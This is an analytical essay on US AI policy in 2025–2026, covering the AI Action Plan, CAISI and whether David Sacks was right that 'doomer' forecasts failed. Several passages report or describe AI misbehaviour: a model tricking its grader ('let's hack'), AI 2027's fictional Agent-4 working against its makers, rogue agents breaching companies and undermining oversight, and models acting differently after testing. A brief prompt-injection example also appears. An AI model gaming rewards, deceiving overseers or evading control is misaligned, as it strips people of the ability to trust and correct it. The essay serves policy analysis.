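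### Who was pleased and who was not

Many of the people most worried about catastrophe also disliked the declaration. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Loss of control was a major subject at the side events, where Bengio was a constant presence, but the leaders said little about it on the main stage. Pierre Vandier, a French admiral who holds a senior NATO command, was an exception among the officials around the summit. The Los Angeles Times reports that he thinks people will one day have to find ways to control AI or "lose control of everything".

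Vance's supporters liked the change of subject. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised his "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. It also praised his preference for "permissionless innovation", or letting people try new things without first asking a regulator. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

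Some people who had no sympathy for Vance's position also wanted less talk of extinction. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit*, another version of the Oxford commentary, calls the declaration a "welcome shift" from the Bletchley summit's focus on existential threats towards work, human rights and sustainability. Macron wanted to cut red tape, but DW reported that he said in his closing address, after Vance had left, that trustworthy AI still needed regulation. A politician could move the conversation away from catastrophe and still favour rules.

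### Kratsios at the Security Council

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, went further than Vance when he spoke to the Security Council on 24 September 2025. He "totally" rejected global governance of AI and said that "ideological fixations", including social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk", were "dangers to progress".

The closest either man's speech comes to denying catastrophic risk is the word "so-called." CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* treats the remark as a sign that the administration doubts AI poses large-scale risks that would justify global rules, which seems a fair reading. But Kratsios gave no reason for the doubt, and he thanked Bengio for his briefing without answering its warning about loss of control. Calling a belief a "fixation" is a claim about people's motives and leaves open whether the belief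 is true.

Like Vance, he conceded AI could do harm. He said improper use could "erode deterrence", destabilise relations between states, and strengthen political control over populations. He promised American national security systems would meet US legal standards on privacy and civil liberties.

Kratsios's case against global governance was partly about risk. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that people will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". Bengio also feared concentrated power, but he worried about the owners of the most capable systems, while Kratsios worried about regulators and international bodies. Both could be right, and people seeking power would have reason to try to take control of a UN agency with real authority over AI.

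No such agency existed, and "centralized control" is a stretch as a description of the scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI that the General Assembly had set up in August. But the push for global regulation that Kratsios opposed was real. At the same session, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and for a binding ban, within a year or so, on weapons that kill without human control. Bengio wanted international "red lines" and agreements that countries could verify.

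America's main rivals sounded more worried than Kratsios. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that AI must stay under human control and that the UN should play the central role in governing it. Russia's delegate doubted that the Council was the right forum, but warned that a race for AI without matching work on safety could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Such statements are easy to make, and neither country offered to stop building anything. But they are relevant to the claim that American caution would only help a rival, because Washington could have tested them by proposing limits and seeing who accepted.

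A person can reject UN control of AI without believing that the danger is small. They might think catastrophe is quite likely but prefer a treaty among the few countries that build frontier models because they see the UN as quite hopeless. Kratsios left some room for this view when he spoke of "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". Critics mostly focused on the possible consequences of the refusal. Axios (2025) pointed out that if AI disasters happen, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with them. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* said effective global governance was already about as remote as it could get.

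Kratsios repeated the rejection at the next AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Brookings reports that the United States still took part in the 2026 session of the UN's dialogue at working level, represented by Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office.

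## What does the AI Action Plan say about catastrophic risk?

Two months before Michael Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" at the Security Council, he, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which includes some serious precautions against catastrophe. Trump had ordered the plan in January. Its 23 pages cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and consist mostly of recommendations to federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the policy database that also covers Biden's order, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the officials kept to near-term actions and existing federal tools.

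The AI Action Plan opens by arguing that the United States must win the AI race because whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. It turns to risk at the end of the introduction, where it promises to stop "malicious actors" from stealing or misusing American technology and to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". It offers little evidence for any of this. All 30 footnotes are to laws, orders and other government documents, and the plan cites Vance's Paris speech for the claim that heavy regulation would paralyse AI. The passages on weapons and pathogens have no footnotes.

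### "Poorly understood"

In its section on research, the AI Action Plan states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It adds that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. Most safety advocates would agree with all of this.

The AI Action Plan's remedy was a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The plan does not define these three terms, but the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with Kratsios, briefly defines them.

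- Interpretability means understanding how AI systems work. Researchers look at the numbers a model computes between the question and the answer, and try to work out which of them led to that answer.
- Control means making sure that AI systems stay under human control. For example, engineers might require a person's approval before a model can send money or delete files, so that a model that misbehaves can't do much damage.
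- Robustness means withstanding attacks. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page that a model is going to read. A robust model ignores it.

The committee's definition of control implies that human control could fail, but the officials didn't go that far. They wanted the research because the armed forces can't safely rely on unpredictable systems where lives are at stake. Safety advocates want much the same research because they fear what the systems might do. This difference in motive probably doesn't matter much for interpretability, since the tools are the same, but it could matter more for control. The armed forces worry about systems that make mistakes, while many safety advocates also worry about systems that behave well in tests and differently afterwards. DARPA could solve the first problem without addressing the second.

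This admission counts against both confident dismissals of catastrophic risk and confident predictions of disaster. If nobody can explain why today's models do what they do, nobody can be confident about whether much more capable ones will follow their instructions. Sacks signed the plan 17 days before he posted that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He wasn't contradicting himself, since the post was about runaway self-improvement and job losses, but its tone was very different from the plan's.

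### Weapons, hacking and DNA

In the AI Action Plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They wanted CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, and to check foreign systems for backdoors, meaning hidden access left by a system's maker.

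The AI Action Plan justified testing American models on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so any dangers in its best models are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. By this argument, even someone who cares only about the race has a reason to look for catastrophic risks at home. But in June, Sacks had estimated that China was three to six months behind. If he was right, a government that discovered a dangerous ability in an American model would have only about that long to prepare.

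Companies could decline to take part in the proposed testing, whereas Biden's reporting rule was compulsory. The officials also didn't say what should happen if a model turned out to be dangerous. As with Biden's rule, the results wouldn't prevent anything unless somebody acted on them.

The White House was firmer on biology. Its AI Action Plan says AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" and proposes controls on the supply of custom DNA, which laboratories can order from specialist companies. Someone trying to build a virus from a recipe would need the DNA whether the recipe came from a chatbot or a textbook. The plan calls for every institution that receives federal research money to use only suppliers that check both the sequence ordered and the customer. It also calls for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, which makes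 sense because someone refused by one company can try another.

This would have been stricter than the system Biden left. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that attest to screening their orders, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. The three officials asked for enforcement in place of "voluntary attestation". The rule wouldn't have applied directly to a terrorist, who is unlikely to hold a federal grant. But suppliers that wanted to keep universities as customers would have had to set up screening, and they might then have screened every customer.

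DNA screening also works equally well against recipes from American models, Chinese models and models that no company controls any more. The White House wanted more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall such a model once people have copied it, and users can often strip out its safeguards. The AI Action Plan praises open models for their value to startups, researchers and American influence, and leaves the decision to release one to its developer. Its section on open models doesn't mention misuse.

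### The rules the White House wanted to loosen

The AI Action Plan first recommends cutting back federal regulations that hinder AI. It proposes asking businesses and the public to identify them, and having the budget office work with agencies to revise or repeal them. It also recommends reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, in case any would "unduly burden AI innovation".

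The AI Action Plan says that Biden's AI order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is easier to defend than the White House's January claim that the order had already slowed innovation, because it is about what the order would lead to.

Three weeks after the Senate rejected a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, the AI Action Plan told agencies with AI-related funds to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The plan also said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It did not define "prudent" or "burdensome", its word for the state regulations it opposed, so agencies had to decide whether a state would lose federal money for requiring tests for catastrophic risk.

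The officials also told NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use or build AI. None of these is a catastrophic risk from AI in the sense used here, so the edits would barely affect the guide's usefulness against such risks. CSET points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so there may have been no references to it to remove.

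By July 2025, the White House had little federal regulation of catastrophic risk left to loosen. The mandate for the quarterly reports had lapsed in January, and the testing agreements were voluntary. The pressure on states mattered more because states were the most likely to write new rules.

### Accepted, open and missing

| Danger | Wording in the plan | How the officials treated it |
|---|---|---|
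| Theft and misuse of American AI | "misused or stolen by malicious actors" | Accepted as real |
| AI-assisted hacking | AI's use for "both cyber offense and defense will expand" | Accepted as real |
| Engineered pathogens | "could create new pathways" | Accepted as likely enough to justify compulsory screening |
| Chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | "may pose novel national security risks" | Open, for CAISI to test |
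| Failure of AI in critical services | "if systems fail" | Open, for agencies to prepare for |
| Unknown dangers | "emerging and unforeseen risks" | Open, for the government to monitor |
| Loss of control | None | Never mentioned |
| Takeoff | None | Never mentioned |
| Extinction | None | Never mentioned |

The AI Action Plan does not mention artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or AI that improves itself. It comes closest to addressing loss of control in the research on "AI control systems" and in a request to check adversaries' models for "malicious behavior", out of concern that a foreign government put it there. The plan also cites the "vastly expanded capabilities" AI might have in future as a reason to guard military data centres against spies.

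Of the three dangerous abilities that Biden's order gave as examples, weapons and cyberattacks survive in the plan, but evading human control does not.

Leaving loss of control out of the plan is weaker than denying that it is a danger. The officials said their goals were for the near term, and they could reasonably have thought loss of control wasn't a near-term problem. But agencies take their priorities from plans like this one, and nobody in the government had to prepare for loss of control specifically.

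### From Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI had been called the US AI Safety Institute until seven weeks before the White House gave it these jobs. The Biden administration created the institute in 2023, and under Biden it agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said at the time that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", according to NIST.

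The institute's priorities changed before it was renamed. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report, describes new instructions that NIST sent to outside scientists who worked with it. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected and asked the scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped a request for tools to trace where content comes from and to label synthetic content. The instructions show what NIST's leaders thought the new administration wanted to hear, but they are not evidence that weapons testing stopped, because a chemist can test whether a model gives good advice on nerve agents without calling the work "AI safety".

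At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Howard Lutnick praised NIST and its AI work, according to a February article in Fortune (2025) on whether the administration would gut the institute. But by 3 June he was complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute had tested models under voluntary agreements.

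Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI kept much of the old work. He told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate AI abilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told it to look for covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI, and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This last task could conflict with the testing, because CAISI's own findings might be the best argument for regulation.

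The word "demonstrable" was probably the biggest change. It's a sensible limit for a laboratory, which can only test the models it has. But the warnings that officials called doomerism are mostly about models that don't exist yet, and nobody can demonstrate what those will do. A government that waits for a demonstration before studying a danger will start late on any that arrives suddenly.

Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie described the center as having the same core mission under a new name. Each view was partly right, since Lutnick kept the weapons tests but left out loss of control.

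### How people received the plan

Safety advocates had expected much worse. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* that expectations had been "rock bottom" and that almost everyone its writer spoke to was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it. They liked the interpretability research, the DNA screening, CAISI's role and the proposed location checks on advanced chips to catch smugglers. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called the biosecurity and cybersecurity recommendations "prudent".

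Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration, told Transformer that some parts of the plan were a "step in the right direction". But he called its omission of loss of control a "missed opportunity" and the plan as a whole "at best a start". Transformer added that better tests are useful only if companies run them, and that no company was required to.

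Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* compared the proposed evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The comparison is too generous, because drug companies need approval to sell a new medicine, while the plan would let AI companies release any model they liked. The group was more critical of the funding condition, which it thought might punish states for adopting stronger transparency, safety or civil rights rules. It also worried that chip exports would strengthen rival countries. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signalled that he would resist if Washington withheld money over the state's laws.

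Companies had reason to be pleased with the plan, since CSET found that officials had adopted many ideas from the best-known respondents to their call for comments, including faster permits, support for open models and more interpretability research. The officials left out immigration, which Google and others had stressed as a way to attract talent. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes praise from Arm, a chip designer, and the Business Roundtable, among others. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software firm Box, liked the plan's focus on "the positive benefits of AI". The White House chose these quotations, so they are poor evidence of what industry as a whole thought.

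The people whom Sacks called doomers supported a good part of the plan he had signed, which suggests that the dispute was not simply between two hostile camps. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Transformer that the plan did well because it recognised that safety and innovation "aren't conflicting values".

### What had happened by October 2026

The Wilson Center checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence up to 27 August 2026 and found that the administration had finished seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify the other 33, some of which may involve secret work. It warned that most of the evidence was paperwork, such as guidance, requests for information and announcements.

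The White House started work on deregulation fairly quickly. Kratsios's office asked for comments on burdensome rules in September 2025. In December Trump signed the order against state AI laws, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. But even here agencies fell behind, missing three deadlines in the December order by more than a month, according to an April report in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

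The government did not put the DNA measures in place. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide screening rule with enforcement, and no scheme for suppliers to share information about customers. These were the only compulsory precautions against a catastrophe that the White House had proposed, so their absence matters more than most of the other gaps. The center's summary does not mention the interpretability programme.

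Testing moved further. CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also published a preliminary assessment, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The public record didn't show whether any agency had used the findings. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST began grading models on private data in July 2026. Keeping the data private prevents a model from scoring well because its training data included the answers.

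NIST had also reorganised the AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside partners, dropping "safety" from the name. According to The National (2026), NIST said the group would focus on "AI innovation and adoption" and that the change would help carry out Trump's plan.

After it was renamed again, the testing centre published its first benchmark with Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The benchmark shows where the safeguards are weak, but it doesn't measure whether a beginner could make a weapon with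 a model's help.

By August 2026 the government had gone beyond the plan in some ways. The July 2025 plan had left decisions about releasing models to their developers. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The White House did not publish the scheme, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, thought the plan's emphasis on national security now looked prescient,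 but that the White House had strayed from it in dealing with security problems.

CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center was struggling. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing safety reports. Officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. Critics feared the White House might alter or bury findings that embarrassed the industry, while others hoped the arrangement would bring more influence and money.

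The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and OpenAI was among those asking for more. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the figure used in earlier sections, the center pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in a million. That is a small reduction, though nobody can measure whether the center achieves it.

In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI. They cover AI agents that act without instructions in ways that undermine their operators' limits or human oversight, a small-scale form of loss of control. The practices call on companies to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and tell the government. NIST presented the guidance as progress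 on the plan's recommendation about incident response, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

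## Was David Sacks right that the doomer predictions had failed?

David Sacks's post on X on 9 August 2025 was mainly about takeoff, a period in which AI improves itself so quickly that its abilities far outrun the ability of people and rivals to respond. The AI Action Plan had left the subject out. In about 600 words, Sacks argued that the "Doomer narratives" had predicted a takeoff and been wrong. His post was the fullest claim about AI risk that any official made that year.

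Sacks was right that no takeoff had happened, and that was still true in October 2026. But the best-known forecast of a takeoff was for 2027, so in August 2025 it couldn't yet have failed. Most of his evidence was also about competition between AI companies, and we can learn little from that about misuse or loss of control.

### What he claimed

Sacks's post, as Marginal Revolution reproduces it, contains four statements that outsiders can check:

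1. No model had pulled away from the rest by improving itself.
2. The leading models cluster around similar scores, and companies keep overtaking one another.
3. Open models offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.
4. Models are "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, so people must prompt them heavily and check what they produce.

He was more careful than his opening line. He wrote that the race "could change", that a few companies might come to dominate once the investment boom ended, and that models were improving strongly. He also quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many combinations of people and AI, not one dominant system that turns everyone into paperclips. (The paperclips come from a thought experiment about a machine that is told to make them and uses up the world doing so.)

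OpenAI had released GPT-5 a few days earlier, and many people found it a smaller advance than its name had led them to expect. Tyler Cowen, the economist who reproduced the post, liked GPT-5 but agreed with Sacks that it did not point to extreme outcomes, destructive or utopian. Others thought Washington was misreading one product launch. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* replied to Sacks that progress was still rapid and cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that the step looked small because OpenAI had released two strong models, o1 and o3, since GPT-4. Mowshowitz also quoted Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, who thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

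### Whom was he answering?

Sacks didn't name any forecasters. The idea he attacked, a takeoff with a single winner, is old. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff is more likely to leave one project far ahead of the others, but he didn't say when a takeoff would happen.

The likeliest target in 2025 was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues had published in April. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Vance had read the scenario, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of it, thought that many of its points had found their way into Washington's own. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research:

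- In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.
- In late 2025, the other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain.
- In early 2026, several rivals match or beat OpenBrain's previous public model. One of the rival models is open-weight.
- In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that writes code better than the best human programmers, and much faster.
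- In September 2027, its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 also has goals its makers didn't intend, and works against them.
- In December 2027, in one of the scenario's two endings, AI is far better than the best people at every mental task.

Kokotajlo's group did describe something close to what Sacks mocked, but they placed it two years after his post. Their expectations for the summer of 2025 roughly matched what he saw around him. They were also uncertain about the timing. They called 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimate was somewhat later, and they said the changes of 2027 might come up to five times faster or slower.

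Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts were sometimes too slow. In a 2021 blog post he put American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, and they came in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. (That blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, so it is a friendly source.)

Other people did make forecasts for 2025 that failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Elon Musk's remark that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which it rates as mostly false. Musk has also warned for years that AI is dangerous, so he is probably the nearest thing to a doomer with a failed prediction for 2025. Anthropic, whose warnings Sacks often attacked, expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit,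 put the chance of this at about 6%. The people officials grouped together as doomers disagreed widely about dates.

| Forecast | For when | Result by October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American limits on chip exports to China (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Mid-2024 | Came early, in late 2022 | Astral Codex Ten |
| AI "smarter than any single human" (Musk) | 2025 | Mostly false | *2025 in AI predictions* |
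| An AI that proves theorems as well as its maker (Victor Taelin, a programmer) | End of 2025 | False | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| "Powerful AI" (Anthropic) | Early 2027 | Not yet due | Redwood Research |
| AI that beats the best human coders | March 2027 | Not yet due | *AI 2027* |
| Superintelligence, in the scenario's darker ending | December 2027 | Not yet due | *AI 2027* |

Sacks could have made a better case from the smaller predictions in *AI 2027*. It predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best score was 74.5%. According to a comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, it also forecast 65% on a test of basic computer tasks, and the best result by 4 August was about 60%. These shortfalls were available the week he posted and were evidence that AI was progressing more slowly than the scenario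 predicted.

AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found in February 2026 that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but AI was speeding up research by less than the group had expected. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The increase probably makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because the group had removed its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the coding miss, from the second calculation.

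The group's timelines lengthened during 2025, and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as an admission that artificial general intelligence would probably not arrive this decade. The timelines then shortened again. The group tracks the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for that point moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Forecasts that move by more than a year in one quarter, in either direction, deserve modest trust.

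### Is one company pulling away?

Sacks was more accurate than *AI 2027* about competition between AI companies. *AI 2027* had imagined rivals three to nine months behind the leader, but Kokotajlo's group conceded in February 2026 that the gap between the top American companies was closer to zero to two months. A reader objected that it no longer made sense to name a leader at all, because different companies were ahead at different things. Sacks had made much the same point about specialisation in August 2025.

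The race has stayed close. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. Its 2026 data show that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. The AI Futures Project adapted its work accordingly. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with two strong rivals only one month behind OpenBrain.

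Sacks also wrote that five major American companies were competing on frontier models. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, couldn't tell which five he meant, since at least eight were doing frontier work. The difference hardly matters to Sacks's argument, because eight competitors would support it better than five.

The close race in 2025 is real but fairly weak evidence against a single winner in 2027, because several companies still competing in 2025 was likely whether or not one of them would win by 2027. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone might have thought the single-winner story was 30% likely, and that a race this close had a 60% chance of happening if the story was true and a 90% chance if it was false. That person should lower their estimate to about 22%.

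A small gap in time can also mean a large gap in ability once AI does most of the research. In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms ten times as fast by June 2027 and 25 times as fast by August. Its Chinese rival is then only two months behind, but in those two months OpenBrain has done 20 to 50 months' worth of ordinary research on algorithms. Companies that now overtake one another every seven weeks might not be able to at that speed.

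Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. A comment on Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that an unreleased OpenAI model had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025, and that it might be a while before a public one did as well. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2, its strongest model in early 2027, for research instead of releasing it. An index of public models could therefore show a tight race for months after one company had privately pulled ahead. Epoch's data don't suggest that this has happened, but data on public models wouldn't show it.

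### Is AI improving itself?

In August 2025, Sacks was barely right that the doomer predictions had failed. METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks where they could use AI tools than on tasks where they couldn't. That finding fits very well with Sacks's claim that people had to prompt models heavily and check the results.

The evidence is more mixed now. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the figure is the company's own estimate, based on its models' ratings of how much Claude had led. Still, so large a rise in six months is hard to attribute to rounding or generous ratings.

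In the same month Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If research were a series of tasks done one after another, and AI did 26% of the work instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require AI to do half the work instantly. In real research some tasks can run in parallel and experiments have to wait for computers, but the basic limit holds. The 26% figure is therefore not proof that a takeoff has begun.

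The missing doubling doesn't prove Sacks right either. *AI 2027* has AI speeding up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026, so its authors weren't expecting much more than a doubling by now. (They do think that reality is well behind them on this measure.)

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. The August 2026 update cites a later METR study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times in April 2026, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Staff at an AI company probably overrate AI, but that would explain the rise only if their enthusiasm had also grown.

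Kokotajlo's group now bases much of its forecast on this number. Its simplest method is to subtract one from the speed-up, which leaves the part that AI adds, and assume that this part doubles at a steady rate until companies no longer need human programmers. Kokotajlo's guesses are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling every five months, and a threshold of 20. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and would put the date in the spring of 2028. If the true speed-up today is only 1.2, the added part starts at 0.2 and takes about 33 months to reach 19, so a disagreement about how useful AI is now moves the date by a year. The method also assumes that the doubling continues, which nobody can check in advance.

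The group has conceded one point to people who doubt a sudden takeoff. Its earlier model left out the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from a better method. Including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely. The change doesn't rule out a takeoff lasting a year or two, which would still be very fast by government standards.

### Open models and "80–90% of the capability"

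Sacks gave no source for the claim about open models, and he didn't say on what scale one model could have 80% of another's capability. On Epoch's index, a score of zero doesn't mean no ability, so a percentage of the top score means very little. A model's lag in time is easier to interpret. In the August 2026 update, the top score was 161 and rising by about 15 points a year. A model with 90% of that score would be about 13 months behind the leader, and a model with 80% would be more than two years behind.

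By that test, open models have done better than Sacks claimed. He wrote that China had "gone all-in on open source", so the best Chinese models are a reasonable stand-in for open ones. The update reports that they were about four months behind on Epoch's index, which works out at roughly 97% of the top score. Kokotajlo's group suspects that the index understates the gap, because with a four-month gap a Chinese model should by then have matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the group doubted that one had.

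Sacks's claim about cost is harder to test because he didn't say whether he meant the price of using a model or the cost of building it. He probably meant the price, since he was explaining why customers would like open models. Building an open model could cost far less than his 10–20%. In another comment on Mowshowitz's essay, a reader guessed that GPT-5 might have cost $700 million to $1 billion to train, against $5–7 million for the Chinese company DeepSeek's best-known models, counting only the final training runs.

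Strong open models are evidence against a single company owning all the ability. But the forecasters had expected an open-weight model to catch up with OpenBrain's previous flagship in early 2026. Open models also make misuse harder to prevent. If they trail the best closed models by four months, governments would have only that long to prepare once a dangerous ability appeared. Sacks presented the spread of open models as good news for customers, which it is, but he didn't discuss how it could also spread dangerous abilities.

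### "Still at zero"

An objective function is the quantity that training pushes a system to maximise, such as the number of test questions it gets right. Taken literally, Sacks's claim was accurate, because developers, not the models, choose what to reward. He concluded that people decide what to do and AI helps in the middle.

But developers could lose control of a model even if it doesn't choose its own objective. They want working software, but they reward what they can measure, such as passing a test. A model in training may find a way to pass the test without doing the work, and the reward then teaches it to do that again. *AI 2027* cites an example from before Sacks's post, in which OpenAI's researchers caught a frontier model tricking the system that graded it. They noticed partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. The model hadn't chosen its objective, but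 it still did something its makers didn't want.

An AI system that doesn't set its own objective can still cause harm, just as a thermostat will overheat a house if somebody installs it next to an open window. The risk depends on whether people can specify the right objective and notice in time when they have failed. Since 2025, AI agents have exceeded their instructions in real incidents as well as in training.

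Sacks had a better point in the looser sense of the phrase, because in 2025 AI was bad at deciding what was worth doing and people still had to do it. That may be changing in research, where deciding which experiment to run next is a large part of the job. The August 2026 update mentions early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at this kind of judgement on questions with checkable answers. Those results are preliminary and such questions are the easier kind, but "zero" no longer looks accurate.

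### What competition can't rule out

Sacks mainly inferred that no single AI can take over if many companies have similar models. That is a reasonable argument against the single-winner scenario, because an AI that tried to seize power would face other systems about as capable, run by people with good reason to stop it. Rivals also have an incentive to publicise each other's failures, and customers can leave a company whose model misbehaves. If the race stays close, these are real protections.

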